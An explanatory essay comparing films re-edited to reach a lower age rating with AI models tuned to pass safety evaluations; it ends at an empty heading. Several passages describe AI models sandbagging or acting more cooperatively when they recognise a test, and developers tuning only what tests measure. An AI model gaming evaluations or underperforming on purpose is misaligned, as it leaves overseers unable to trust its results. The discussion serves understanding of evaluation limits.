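# Re-editing films to reach a rating, and tuning AI models to pass safety evaluations

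## Film ratings, safety evaluations and the comparison between them

In August 2026 Warner Bros cut about five seconds of injury detail from its dinosaur film *The End of Oak Street*, which moved the film from a 15 to a 12A in British cinemas. Children under 12 can see a 12A film if an adult comes with them. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which sets these ratings, did not order the cut. According to the BBFC's public entry on the film, *The End of Oak Street* (2026), the distributor chose to make the cut to get the 12A it had asked for, and could have had a 15 without it. The length of the cut is inferred from running times in *BBFC Cuts by the Year* (2026), a list on the enthusiasts' site Melon Farmers, which gives 99 minutes 12 seconds for the cinema version and 99 minutes 17 seconds for the uncut Blu-ray, rated 15.

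AI developers also test their products against thresholds. Before a company releases a new model, it runs safety evaluations to check whether the model gives harmful answers, takes harmful actions or has dangerous abilities. A result on the wrong side of a threshold can lead to delay, extra protections or legal duties. The company might respond by making the model safer, or it might do roughly what Warner Bros did and change only the few things the tests detect. Re-editing films for ratings is fairly easy to study, because distributors have done it for decades and the BBFC publishes notes on what they removed. It is much harder for outsiders to see what an AI company does before a test.

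### What a rating board does

A rating board watches a film before its release and assigns it an age category. The rating applies only to the exact cut the board watched.

The BBFC is an independent, not-for-profit body that classifies cinema films on behalf of the local authorities that license cinemas, according to the BBFC's *What We Do*. The film industry founded it in 1912, when those authorities had begun to censor films by standards that differed widely from place to place. Councils can still overrule its ratings. In 1993, some showed *Mrs. Doubtfire* as a PG after the BBFC had rated it 12, according to *Film ratings*, a BBFC page for children. The cinema categories are U, PG, 12A, 15 and 18. Cinemas cannot admit anyone below the stated age to a 15 or an 18, even with a parent.

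At least two of the board's examiners, called compliance officers, usually watch each cinema film. They apply published guidelines, and the current edition came into force on 1 May 2024 after the board consulted 12,000 people, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*. The officers look at content such as bad language, drugs, sex and violence, and also weigh context, tone and how the film leaves an audience feeling. In 2025 the board classified a record 1,315 features for cinemas. It rated four in five of them 15 (45%) or 12A (35%), the two ratings that *The End of Oak Street* moved between.

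The American board is the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), an independent division of the Motion Picture Association, the large studios' trade body. The association set it up together with the cinema owners' association. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) call the system voluntary, although the association's own members must submit every film they plan to show in US cinemas. The raters are all parents, and they choose the rating (G, PG, PG-13, R or NC-17) that they believe most American parents would think right. An R admits under-17s only with a parent or guardian, so it is less strict than a British 15.

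The content that boards assess varies by degree, but ratings are separate categories, such as 12A and 15. A wound can be on screen for a moment or for several seconds, in close-up or at the edge of the frame. There must therefore be a threshold at which a small difference in the film changes its rating. That threshold is usually a matter of judgement, but CARA has one that depends mostly on counting words. A single use of one of the harsher sexually derived words, as an expletive, means at least a PG-13. A second use means an R, unless two thirds of the raters decide in a special vote that most parents would accept the lower rating. A distributor whose film contains the word twice knows exactly what to cut.

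Distributors care about ratings mainly because of money. The BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that films are costly, that companies often aim for a particular rating to increase their takings, and that U, PG and 12A can draw a larger audience than 15 and 18. Box-office figures are consistent with this. Televisual's *Gap widens between box office success and critical acclaim* reports a BBFC analysis of the ten highest-grossing films in the UK each year. Since 2016, two or fewer of the ten, on average, have been rated 15 or 18, whereas the share was 43% in an earlier ten-year period that included the early 1990s. These figures do not show that cutting a given film raises its income, since studios plan many of their most expensive films for families from the start. Some distributors of horror films, however, prefer an 18 to a 15 because it shows the audience how strong the film is.

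### Cuts the law compels and cuts the distributor chooses

The Hindi adventure film *Sholay* (1975) returned to British cinemas in December 2025 without some of its horse falls. The BBFC had required their removal, and its *Sholay* (2025) describes the falls as cruel and dangerous. The decision was based on the *Cinematograph Films (Animals) Act 1937*, which prohibits anyone from showing or supplying a film whose production may have involved suffering to animals. Even an 18 rating would not have solved the problem, because the Act applies whatever the age of the audience. The same is true of other criminal laws, including those on obscenity and indecent images of children. The BBFC's *The Criminal Law* explains that the board may not pass material that is likely to break these laws.

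*The End of Oak Street* was lawful uncut, and Warner Bros could have released it at the rating on offer, but the company wanted a lower one. A cut that a distributor chooses to make for this reason is called a category cut. The BBFC tells its young readers that "cut for category" is the most common sort of cut in the UK.

The length of a cut doesn't show whether it was compulsory or voluntary, meaning that the distributor could have left the film alone. When the BBFC considered the comedy *Ali G: Who Iz I?* in October 2026, it cited the Protection of Children Act 1978 for a compulsory cut. The British version is 13 seconds shorter than the uncut Irish one, according to Melon Farmers' running times. The voluntary cut to the dinosaur film also removed only seconds.

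Only the category cut, made to get a less restrictive rating, is an interesting comparison for AI evaluations. Few people would suspect a trick when a developer removes something illegal from a product, because the developer is obeying the law. People become suspicious when a developer could release a model unchanged under stricter conditions but alters it to qualify for easier ones.

### AI models and what their evaluations measure

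The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts text well across an enormous body of writing. This process produces both what the model knows and how it tends to respond, but a person can't easily look up either one in the weights. A developer has no way to locate the weights that hold a recipe for a poison comparable to how a film editor can find the frame where a wound appears.

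Tuning is further training of an existing model to change how it responds. The developer supplies examples of good answers, or has people or other models score the model's answers, and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A model that declines to help with a weapon has usually learned to do so this way. A safeguard is a protection placed around the model that leaves its weights unchanged, such as a filter that stops certain requests before they reach the model, or a set of standing instructions that the developer puts in front of every conversation.

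A version of an AI system consists of an exact set of weights, its instructions and its safeguards, so it has more parts than a version of a film. The same weights with different instructions are a different version and may give different answers to the same test.

In *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien separates safety evaluations that test for dangerous capabilities from those that test propensity. Capability tests measure what a model is able to do, such as answer questions about making biological or chemical agents, find a weakness in a computer system and write the code to exploit it, or copy itself across the internet. Propensity tests measure what the model tends to do when it has the choice, for instance whether it disables oversight to avoid being shut down, or tells users what they want to hear instead of the truth. In simpler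 tests, the evaluator sends the model a list of harmful requests and counts the refusals.

A model might refuse every question about nerve agents and still have the chemistry in its weights. A count of its refusals would then look excellent but be weak evidence about what the model is able to do.

Evaluation results can affect how a company releases a model and what the law requires of it. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each have a written framework that ties decisions about release, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds. O'Brien describes evaluations as informing where a model stands against those thresholds. If an evaluation shows that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company's own policy may require stronger filters or tighter limits on access. Results can also matter under the European Union's AI Act, which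 treats a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk. Benchmarks are one way to establish that a model has such capabilities. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents to the authorities.

Developers want high scores on tests of refusals but low scores on tests of dangerous capability, where their position is close to that of a film distributor who hopes the examiners will find less gore. Who runs the test also varies, from the developer's own staff to an outside body auditing the developer's claims.

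### Four claims inside the comparison

The suggestion that developers might treat safety evaluations the way distributors treat ratings combines several claims, any of which could be true of films and false of models.

1. **A threshold creates an incentive.** Where a small difference in the result changes the category, whoever bears the cost of the stricter category has a reason to produce that difference. For a distributor the cost is lost ticket sales. For a developer it would be a later release, or a product with more restrictions on it than a rival's. The claim would be weak if those costs turned out to be minor, or if a developer stood to lose more from a model that later caused harm.

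2. **The party tested learns what is measured.** The BBFC publishes its guidelines and says that most major film companies know the standards at 12A and 15 very well. It also offers what the BBFC's *Advice viewings* describe: a screening of an unfinished film, after which the board explains the likely rating. The distributor may then remove material to bring the rating down. AI developers often know their tests even more closely, having written some of them and read the published questions of others. A held-out test, made up of items the developer has not seen and cannot train on, is meant to prevent this.

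3. **It changes only that.** When the BBFC advises on cuts, it tries to suggest the fewest that will achieve the rating, and those that disturb the story least. On *The Hunger Games* about 20 seconds of cuts and changes at the advice stage, and some seven more later, were enough, according to the BBFC's *The Hunger Games*. The matching claim about AI is that a developer can aim tuning or a safeguard at the tested answers and at little else.

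4. **The rest stays as it was.** This concerns the effect of the change, where the previous claim was about its target. A cut of a few seconds could alter the feel of a whole film, and tuning on a few hundred answers could shift a model's conduct in situations that nobody tested. In the case of *The End of Oak Street* a good deal plainly stayed. The BBFC still lists sustained and intense scenes of threat in the 12A version, and dinosaurs that occasionally feed on human corpses.

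If all four hold, the likely outcome is a surface change, which improves the measured result without a matching change in what the measurement stands for. A 12A is supposed to mean that a film suits most children of 12 and over. If the missing five seconds were the only thing that made *The End of Oak Street* unsuitable for them, then cutting those seconds made the film suitable, and the new rating is accurate, however little else changed. The size of an edit therefore cannot show whether the change is only on the surface without some account of what the category is for. Similarly, tuning that affects only a narrow set of a model's answers may be a trick, or it may be a complete repair of a narrow fault.

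The four claims all concern something a developer does to a model. A separate problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, which O'Brien calls evaluation awareness. Such a model may perform below its real ability on a test of dangerous skills, or act more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use, even if the developer neither intended this nor knew about it. Films have no equivalent problem, because a film plays the same way for an examiner as for a paying audience.

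## How a film is re-edited to reach a requested rating

Many distributors know which rating they want before the BBFC sees any of the film, and they can request it when they submit. Distributors often request a 12A for action blockbusters, according to the board's annual report for 2022, quoted in Film Stories' *The annual BBFC report* (2023). The board welcomes these requests because they show which audience the distributor hopes to reach.

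### From the request to the certificate

A distributor that is unsure its film will get the rating it wants can book an advice viewing with the BBFC. According to the board's *Advice Services*, it accepts scripts, black-and-white copies and films with parts of the sound and picture missing, and charges less than for a formal classification. The stated aim is to help distributors get the rating they asked for wherever that is viable.

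The advice does not bind the board, which can reach a different decision on the finished film, particularly if the content has changed or has a stronger impact in a cinema than it had in the unfinished copy. The board may also decline to suggest cuts if the changes would be extensive and complex, according to the BBFC's *FAQs*, archived in 2019.

The BBFC has advised distributors on cuts for almost a century, even though it also regulates them. It says that without this advice, distributors would make their own cuts and remove more than they needed to. It also wants films to reach the widest appropriate audience.

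The distributor next submits the film formally, and this version must be the full, final edit with the final sound mix. If the film still exceeds the guidelines for the requested rating, the BBFC can send a list of cuts, and the distributor can make them or accept the higher rating. A distributor that has not accepted the rating has 42 days to request a free reconsideration. The BBFC warns that staff look at the film afresh, so the second decision may be stricter than the first. After that, the distributor can appeal to the local authorities that license cinemas. If it accepts the rating instead, the BBFC issues a certificate, which cinemas show on a black card before the film.

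### *The Hunger Games*

*The Hunger Games* (2012) went through nearly all of these steps. It adapts a bestselling novel about a totalitarian state that makes children fight one another to the death on television. The novel was particularly popular with readers aged 11 to 14, and a 15 rating would have prevented most of them from seeing the film in cinemas.

The distributor sent an unfinished version for advice in January 2012 and asked for a 12A. The guidelines at the time allowed moderate violence at 12A if it did not dwell on detail or emphasise injuries or blood, though occasional gory moments were permitted if the context justified them. The examiners noted the dark tone, the threat to sympathetic characters and the sight of children using knives. They also had to decide whether a story about children killing children could be a 12A at all. The BBFC concluded that viewers aged 12 to 14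 were likely to find the film's handling of its theme acceptable. But it told the distributor that the blood and injury in certain sequences were unlikely to pass at 12A, and that the film could have a 15 without any cuts.

The distributor changed some shots and returned for a second advice viewing. This time the board's director, David Cooke, and its presidents watched the film. They discussed further reductions with the company, particularly to the blood in the battle that opens the games. By the end of the advice stage the distributor had altered about 20 seconds. It had digitally removed or covered blood and wounds in about 14 seconds of footage, and had cut another six to eight seconds outright. The changes were mainly in five places:

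- a recording of an earlier games, which the new contestants study
- the opening battle
- an attack on one character by creatures
- a scene in which the heroine injures herself
- a shot of a knife held to someone's face

These timings are the distributor's estimate, which the BBFC asked for because it does not keep copies of the versions it sees for advice.

When the revised film arrived for formal classification in February 2012, it still contained too much blood for a 12A. For that rating, the board required four more cuts, some to shots the company had already toned down. An uncut 15 was still available. The distributor digitally altered about seven more seconds, and the film received its 12A in March.

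About 21 of the affected seconds stayed in the film with the blood painted out or obscured, so the changes shortened the cinema version by only six to eight seconds. Running times alone can therefore understate how much a distributor has changed.

The same caution applies to *The End of Oak Street*, whose 12A version is five seconds shorter than the uncut disc. That difference measures only the footage Warner Bros removed, and the company may also have darkened or covered details in shots it kept. The BBFC says only that Warner Bros made cuts to remove strong injury detail. Its entry mentions no advice viewing, although the BBFC normally publishes changes made after one. This suggests that Warner Bros made the cuts at the formal stage, in early August 2026, less than two weeks before the film opened. The BBFC's short description of the 12A version lists moderate threat, violence, injury detail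 and infrequent strong language. Melon Farmers lists "strong injury detail, threat" for the uncut disc.

### Ballots and repeat screenings in the United States

The American process has similar stages but takes place almost entirely in private. Under the Motion Picture Association's 2020 rules, the head of CARA may agree to look at a script or some scenes in advance and say what rating the material suggests. The company must keep this advice confidential, and neither the raters nor the appeals board considers it when judging the film.

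CARA rates a film only after its raters have watched the completed version. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot, then the group discusses the film and agrees on a rating. Each rater then fills in a final ballot listing the content they think requires that rating. The distributor never sees the ballots, but a senior rater tells the distributor's chosen representative the result.

If the company doesn't like the rating, it can re-edit the film and submit it again. The rules don't limit the number of versions, but they let the head of CARA control the time between screenings so that repeated viewing doesn't make raters less sensitive to the material. A rater who has watched a stabbing five times may find it mild in the sixth version, even if the editor has hardly changed it. Without enough time between screenings, a distributor could lower a rating partly by resubmitting the film repeatedly.

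Appeals are much more restricted. A company can appeal each version once, up to a total of two appeals per film, and can ask only for the next less restrictive rating. The appeals board can overturn a rating only if two thirds of the members voting think it clearly erroneous. Neither side may mention how the rating would affect the film's earnings. A company that loses can still re-edit the film and submit a new version, which must be the easier route for most films.

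### Counting expletives

CARA's limit of one harsh expletive for a PG-13 is the most predictable rating rule in either country. If a character uses the word in a sexual sense, even a single use normally means an R.

Raters can vote by a two-thirds majority to excuse the extra words because of the context or manner in which the characters use them, or because the words are inconspicuous. A distributor can be confident that the language will not rule out a PG-13 only if it removes the extra words.

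The British standard has no such number. According to the BBFC's *A Guide to Language*, a 12A film may contain infrequent strong language, and examiners consider how the actors deliver it. An aggressive or sexual use can lead to a higher rating than a comic one, and a short television episode can contain fewer uses than a feature film. Film Stories reports that *Aftersun* (2022) got a 12A with five uses of "fuck", whereas the American rule would put it at R unless the raters voted otherwise. A British distributor whose film has six or seven uses can't be sure that deleting one will be enough, which makes an advice viewing more useful.

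### Nine versions of *Scream*

Wes Craven, the director of the horror film *Scream* (1996), submitted nine versions before the American ratings board agreed to an R. Melon Farmers' *Scream* (2014) reconstructs the dispute from the board's memos and the recollections of Craven and the film's editor. The board gave Craven's cut an NC-17, which bars children altogether. Craven at first refused to change anything, but he gave in because Bob Weinstein, whose company was releasing the film, would not put it out with that rating.

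The board objected to six scenes. Its main concern was blood and gore in motion. Bloodstained clothes were acceptable, but wounds that visibly bled were not. Craven's changes followed that distinction closely:

- In the opening murder he removed a shot of intestines spilling out and rearranged the surrounding footage to cover the gap.
- He shortened a view of a body hanging from a tree, and sped up the shot that moves towards it by removing every other frame.
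- He took a few frames from a death in a garage door.
- He cut away from a man with a slit throat before the man could properly react.
- Near the end, two stabbings moved off-screen, where the audience only hears them.
- A shot of a hand dripping blood gave way to one of a hand fidgeting.

The trims for which Melon Farmers gives timings add up to only about seven seconds. All the murders are still in the film.

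Craven kept one shot by lying to the board. When it wanted him to cut a slow-motion stabbing, he replied that it was the only take he had, because the scene had so upset the actress, Drew Barrymore. He later admitted that this was untrue. The board could not check his claim because it saw only the material he chose to submit.

The raters watched the final version on 8 November 1996, about six weeks before the film opened. There was no fixed limit on resubmissions, but Craven complained that the process had gone on for weeks and was very expensive, because the changes came at the end of production, when the editing was finished and the sound mix was under way.

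### What a lower rating is worth

Films rated 12A take a much larger share of the British box office than their share of releases. In *Raters Gonna Rate*, Follows compared the two shares for each rating, using figures from the UK Film Council and the British Film Institute. His averages for 2004 to 2011 are old, but they cover whole years of releases, not just the biggest hits.

| Rating | Share of films released | Share of box office |
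|---|---|---|
| U | 6% | 14% |
| PG | 16% | 19% |
| 12A | 28% | 40% |
| 15 | 40% | 23% |
| 18 | 10% | 5% |

On these figures the average 12A earned roughly two and a half times as much as the average 15. More recent top-ten lists in Televisual also suggest that 12As earn more. A borderline film that moves down from 15 is unlikely to gain nearly that much, because the 12A average includes big franchises that would draw crowds for other reasons. But it can sell tickets to people under 15, and to families who would have stayed at home or picked another film because one child was too young. Momentum Pictures had this audience in mind when it agreed to cut *The Woman in Black* from a 15 to a 12A, according to Screen Daily.

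In the United States, a strict rating also restricts advertising. Law Journal Newsletters' *The Art of Appealing MPAA Film Ratings* notes that distributors of NC-17 films generally could not run television advertisements before 10 pm, had more trouble placing print advertisements, and found some cinemas reluctant to show the films. Even an R puts off some adults, who expect more sex, violence or swearing than they want to see. These drawbacks make it easy to understand why Weinstein refused to release *Scream* as an NC-17.

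It is hard to say how often distributors cut films to get a lower rating. The BBFC (2010) reported that distributors cut eleven cinema films for this reason in 2009. Follows cites a count of 585 films that the board rated for cinemas in 2002. If the board rated a similar number in 2009, the eleven were about 2% of the total. The BBFC's announcement of its 2025 results doesn't include a comparable figure.

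The count of eleven is probably too low. It may not include films that companies changed between an advice viewing and the formal submission, which is when most of the changes to *The Hunger Games* happened. It can't include scenes that a studio toned down on its own, using the guidelines, before the board saw the film.

### Why the threshold is easy to reach

Some distributors need to remove only one word to get a lower rating. The BBFC gave the cartoon *Smallfoot* a PG in September 2018 because of one use of "crap". Ten days later, with the word removed, it was rated U (Melon Farmers, 2018). Paramount removed the same word from a *Tad the Lost Explorer* film in 2022, with the same result. Published criteria make such edits possible. If a company knows that only mild bad language separates its film from a U, it has no reason to change anything else.

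It is harder to edit a film to meet criteria that rely on judgement, so feedback before the rating decision helps. The makers of the animated film *Forgotten Island* (2026) wanted a PG, but the BBFC told them after an advice viewing that a 12A was more likely. The reasons included a knife, fireworks and references to tattooing, which the board counted as dangerous behaviour. Few producers would have guessed from the guidelines that the tattooing references would matter. The makers removed these moments and some injury detail, and Melon Farmers lists the finished film as a PG.

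Advice can also shape a scene before it is complete. The distributor of the superhero film *Black Adam* (2022) showed the BBFC a version with unfinished effects, in which the hero tears a villain in half, revealing a molten core instead of bloody innards. The board said this level of detail would probably pass at 12A, but noticeably more blood would need a higher rating. The effects team then knew how far it could go, and the final version got the 12A without cuts.

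Resubmitting a film helps when both the criteria and the board's advice leave some doubt about how much to change. The company can make small changes, learn from the board's answer whether they were enough, and stop as soon as the rating changes. According to the BBFC's *VOD Streaming*, the BBFC supplies a list of cuts for streaming titles on request and views the new version free of charge, as long as the company has made only those edits.

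A film company has to pay editors, wait for a screening and meet a release date. An AI developer that runs a published test on its own model faces fewer of these limits. It can retune the model and run the test again whenever it wants, without anyone outside the company knowing how many tries it took.

Cuts do not guarantee the requested rating. The distributor of the Indian comedy *Jolly LLB 3* (2025) removed some of the bloodier violence and moments of suicide to get a 12A, yet Melon Farmers lists the cut version as a 15. The distributor of the Indian epic *RRR* (2022) also wanted a 12A, but the BBFC decided that cuts were not viable because the film had too much violence. *The Batman* (2022) was a 15 largely because its tone was dark throughout and its world less fantastical than in earlier Batman films, according to the BBFC's report in Film Stories. A tone that runs through a film of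 nearly three hours is much harder to remove than a single shot of a wound.

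## What rating cuts remove and what they leave in the film

*The Woman in Black* (2012) is dark in tone, like *The Batman*, but its distributor lowered its rating from 15 to 12A by cutting six seconds and softening some other moments. In this ghost story, a young lawyer visits a remote village and finds a vengeful spirit making children kill themselves. The 12A version keeps that plot and most of the gloom. The changes may be enough for someone worried about a few frightening images, but anyone who thinks the story itself is unsuitable for a 12-year-old will see them as cosmetic.

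### *The Woman in Black*

According to the BBFC's *The Woman In Black*, the board thought the film was on the border between 12A and 15. Several things favoured the lower rating. Many children already knew the story, because the book was on the national curriculum and schools took pupils to the stage play. The period setting distanced the film from real life, and quieter scenes separated the frightening ones. The bleak mood and the child suicides favoured a 15, as did the board's expectation that the film's star, Daniel Radcliffe, would attract *Harry Potter* fans who might not normally choose a scary film.

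Two scenes were too strong for a 12A, one in which the ghost appears to hang herself and another in which a young girl smashes an oil lamp and sets herself on fire. The board asked for reductions to both, plus smaller changes elsewhere, and offered a 15 rating for the uncut film as the alternative. The distributor removed six seconds, darkened certain shots and turned down the sound effects behind some of the sudden shocks.

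After the release, 134 people wrote to the BBFC to complain that the film was too dark and unsettling for a 12A. They objected mainly to its mood, which the cuts had hardly changed. The board then included the film in the public research for its 2014 guidelines, where 89% supported the 12A and 11% wanted a higher rating. This is better evidence of general opinion than the complaints, since people who are content with a rating rarely write in. But it doesn't show that the cuts were necessary, because the BBFC gives no figure for how many people would have accepted the uncut film at 12A. The board still judged the two versions differently, giving the uncut DVD a 15 and describing its horror as "strong" where it had called the cut version's "intense".

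### What viewers notice

*Cutting film violence* (Berry, Gray and Donnerstein, 1999) reports three experiments that compared American students' reactions to violent material with and without specific graphic scenes. The first experiment used a 90-second clip, and the third used a complete film in its American and British versions. In all three, the students rated the cut version as less violent, even when the cuts were minor and came in the middle of a whole film. Women enjoyed the cut film more and said it aroused them less, while men reported no difference in either enjoyment or arousal.

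These experiments compared versions of the same material, so they isolate the effect of the editing, which few other studies of film ratings do. They support the view that a brief cut can make a real difference to an audience. But the participants were students rather than 12-year-olds, and they reported only their impressions of the film. Berry and colleagues did not measure whether the cut version taught them anything different about violence.

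Cuts can also change what a scene means. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, a chapter in *Sexuality in the Movies*, gives the example of *Straw Dogs* (1971), in which a group of men rape the main character's wife. She responds to the first assault with pleasure but is horrified by the second, which is more violent. Cuts made for the ratings board removed almost all of the second assault from the American release. The cut version showed less sexual violence but arguably gave a worse picture of rape, because audiences saw mainly the assault she seems to welcome.

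The cuts to a film depend heavily on what the ratings board objects to. Spike Lee had to trim four shots involving sex to get his film about the serial killer David Berkowitz from an NC-17 to an R, according to Mental Floss' *Mainstream Movies Originally Rated NC-17*. Lee was puzzled that the board never mentioned the violence. James, in *The Failed NC-17 Rating, Screen Violence and Sexuality*, sees this as a general pattern in which directors can explore the extremes of violence within an R, but not the extremes of sex.

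The director Wayne Kramer argues in *In My Opinion* that the trims raters suggest are arbitrary, and claims that at least 50 R-rated films from the previous 20 years had content as strong as that of *Running Scared*, which Kramer directed. Kramer is hardly a neutral witness, since the film had trouble with the board. But if raters do apply uneven standards, two films with the same rating may have had very different material cut to get it.

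### Gun violence with the blood left out

Much of the evidence on what remains in films with lower ratings comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Its researchers take half of the 30 highest-grossing films of each year and divide each film into five-minute segments. Trained coders mark a segment if a character fires a gun and hits another character. Each segment counts once, however many shootings it contains. *G.I. Joe: Retaliation* (2013), for example, has 22 segments, nine of which contain gun violence.

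In 2013 Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues reported that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, the first full year of that rating. A later summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center says it had more than doubled. In 1985, PG-13 films contained about as much gun violence as films rated G or PG. After that the rate fell in G and PG films and did not change in R-rated ones, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Dramatic rise of gun violence seen in PG-13 movies*. By 2012 PG-13 films contained more gun violence than R-rated films, and the Annenberg centre found that this remained true through 2015.

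The researchers argue that PG-13 films differ from R-rated ones in their "erasure of the consequences" (blood and suffering). Characters who shoot or get shot in PG-13 films are also more likely to be comic-book heroes and antiheroes.

Meanwhile, the share of the 30 most popular films rated PG-13 rose from less than a third in 1985–87 to more than half in 2013–15, and the share rated R fell from 40% to 23%. The researchers describe a gradual shift of violent content from R to PG-13.

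The distributor of *The Hunger Games* removed some blood from the film to get a British 12A, but the Annenberg figures can't show how often studios do this to films that would otherwise be rated R, because they describe trends across different films. A studio may plan a bloodless film from the first draft, and the growing number of superhero films would raise the figures without any re-editing.

The ratings board may also have become more lenient. *MPAA Ratings Creep* (Leone and Barowski, 2011) compared PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006 and found a significant increase in violent content. A more lenient board would produce that increase, and distributors would need fewer cuts to get a PG-13.

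The counting method also has weaknesses. A single shot and a massacre count the same if each fits into one segment. Jamieson and Romer (2021), in *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime*, used the same rule for television series and acknowledged that it probably underestimates the amount of gun use. The count also ignores blood, so a distributor could paint out every wound in a film without changing its score, as long as viewers could still tell that the bullets hit someone. Although this makes the count a poor measure of how graphic a film is, it is useful for measuring the violence that remains after the graphic material is removed.

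An earlier study, which Jamieson and Romer also worked on, measured how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, the explicitness of both correlated with the rating overall. But ratings have been a much poorer guide to how often characters shoot each other.

### Films and real shootings

The critics' larger worry is that gun violence on screen encourages real gun violence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Rise in Gun Violence in Top U.S. Movies* describes an August 2025 paper that compared the two. The researchers coded more than 8,000 five-minute segments of popular films from 2000 to 2021 and found that the rate of gun violence had risen by about 200%. In television dramas it rose by about 40%. According to Dolan (2025), in *New study links rising gun violence in movies to increase in youth firearm homicides*, the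 increase in films closely matched the growth in gun homicides among Americans aged 15 to 24 and accounted statistically for about 45% of the variation in them.

Two things that rise over the same two decades will usually correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Handgun sales also rose, but the researchers reply that if sales were the only cause, gun suicides should have followed the same trend, and they did not. They also found that changes in child poverty matched the homicide trend poorly. These findings count against two other explanations, but many others remain possible. National figures cannot show whether the young people who shot someone had watched more of these films than anyone else, and the researchers call for studies of individuals.

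The paper provides even less evidence about re-editing. Its sample combined PG-13 films with R-rated ones such as *Deadpool*, so the overall trend cannot show whether bloodless gun violence has a stronger or weaker influence than bloody gun violence.

### What parents think of bloodless violence

For *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (2018), Romer, Jamieson and colleagues surveyed 610 American parents of children aged 6 to 17 from an online panel and showed each four 90-second film clips. One group, chosen at random, saw characters with a good reason to use a gun, in films such as *Taken* and *White House Down*. The other group saw gun use that was harder to justify, in *Skyfall*, *Jack Reacher*, *Sicario* and *Training Day*. The last two films are rated R, so the researchers edited out the blood and suffering to make the clips resemble PG-13 violence.

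After each clip, the parents answered the same questions. The table gives the estimated differences between the groups at the first clip.

| Question | Scale | Justified compared with unjustified violence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the character justified? | 1 to 5 | 2.27 points higher |
| How upset did you feel? | 1 to 6 | 1.26 points lower |
| Would you let your own child see the film? | 1 to 7 | 0.44 points higher |
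| From what age is the film acceptable? | 6 to 18 | 0.85 years younger |

The researchers then estimated that a fairly permissive parent, a 40-year-old with a 14-year-old child who had already seen the film, would accept the justified violence from age 15 and the unjustified violence from just under 16. Parents who went to the cinema very often would accept even the unjustified violence from close to 13.

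The parents in both groups grew more upset with each clip, but those watching justified violence also became more willing to let children see it. Romer and colleagues conclude that parents accept this violence largely because they approve of the reasons for it.

The ages parents chose suggest that most do not regard a gunfight as suitable for a 13-year-old just because nobody bleeds. But the experiment can't show how much difference removing the blood makes, because no parent saw the same clips with the blood left in. The clips were also short and violent, and parents might judge the full films less strictly. Parents who had already seen the films did choose lower ages, but by less than three months.

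### Sanitised or suitable

In Medical Xpress' *Parents say intense gun violence in PG-13 movies appropriate for teens* (2018), Romer argues that the film industry is exploiting the rating system. Film-makers leave out blood and suffering to win a PG-13 and a wider audience, in Romer's account, while the remaining violence may be just as brutal and harmful. On this view, the cuts might even make things worse, because they remove the part that would put a child off. Romer and colleagues point to research on smoking and alcohol, where films that omit the harmful consequences can increase imitation among adolescents. They also cite an experiment in which children aged 8 to 12 who had briefly watched gun use in a film went on to play with a real gun and pull the trigger. The experiment supports a concern about guns on screen, but it does not establish that blood would have discouraged the children.

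The boards answer that a rating concerns what the film shows, so removing a graphic image is a real change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center quotes the director of the American ratings board, who defended comic-book violence to the Associated Press as "a less realistic kind of violence that's neither graphic nor brutal". Berry and colleagues' results support the boards' argument, since viewers found the cut versions less violent.

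The American board tries to predict what most parents would think of a film. Piepenburg (2018), in *Not Yet Rated*, notes that the raters need no training in child development. Jack Valenti, who created the system, wanted people who could put themselves in a parent's position and specifically rejected social scientists. Piepenburg would prefer ratings based on research. Under the present rule, a film could teach children that guns solve problems cleanly and still deserve its PG-13 if most parents didn't mind.

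This makes the parents' answers more awkward for the board than the homicide figures. If parents think 15 is the right age, a PG-13 seems too mild by the board's own standard. The board can reply that PG-13 is only a warning to parents, and that an R would require 15- and 16-year-olds to bring an adult. Its survey, *American Parents Views on Movie Ratings*, found that a majority of parents thought the films they had seen in the past year had the appropriate rating. Part of the trouble is that the American system has no category between 13 and 17. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement of the experiment, Romer suggested that parents may want a PG-15. Without one, removing some blood can move a film from R to PG-13, even if parents would lower the suitable age by only a year or so.

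The BBFC has responded more directly to the charge that cuts sanitise violence. It received 43 complaints about *The Hunger Games*, covering the violence, the theme and the cuts. Some came from young fans of the book who felt that cutting the violence would weaken the film's impact. In July 2012 the board's Advisory Panel on Children's Viewing, made up of experts in fields such as child welfare and development, discussed the 12A version and looked at the material the distributor had removed. According to the BBFC, the panel thought the 12A appropriate and concluded that the remaining violence was "sufficiently aversive to convey the horror of the situation".

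The BBFC set up this panel itself, so the panel's verdict is not independent, and it concerns only one film. But the panel asked the right question, which was whether a film about children killing each other is still horrifying without the blood or has become a cheerful adventure. Counting wounds or gunshots could not have answered that. The members, who unlike most cinema-goers had seen what was removed, thought *The Hunger Games* was still horrifying.

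### Nothing hidden in the rated version

All these disputes are about material that anyone can watch. The complainants who found *The Woman in Black* too dark had seen the same version as the examiners who gave it a 12A. Years later, researchers could watch the films of 1985 and count the shootings. They might disagree with the board about how a scene would affect a child, but they could check whether the scene was in the film.

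A film lasts about two hours and the board watches all of it, so the examiners have seen everything the distributor leaves in the rated version. An AI model can respond to far more questions than anyone could ask it, so evaluators have a much harder time establishing what tuning has left unchanged.

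## Different versions for different countries and audiences

British cinemas showed the superhero film *Aquaman* (2018) with slightly less blood than American ones. The film got a PG-13 in the United States without changes. In the UK, the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) told Warner Bros after an advice viewing that the film would probably be rated 15, but that it could have the 12A the company wanted if two scenes were less bloody. According to the BBFC's *Aquaman*, Warner Bros reduced the blood on screen and removed no footage. Melon Farmers reports that the British version lacks a small red patch on the hero's shoulder after a stabbing and a spurt of blood when an enemy slashes his back.

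### Where each board draws its line

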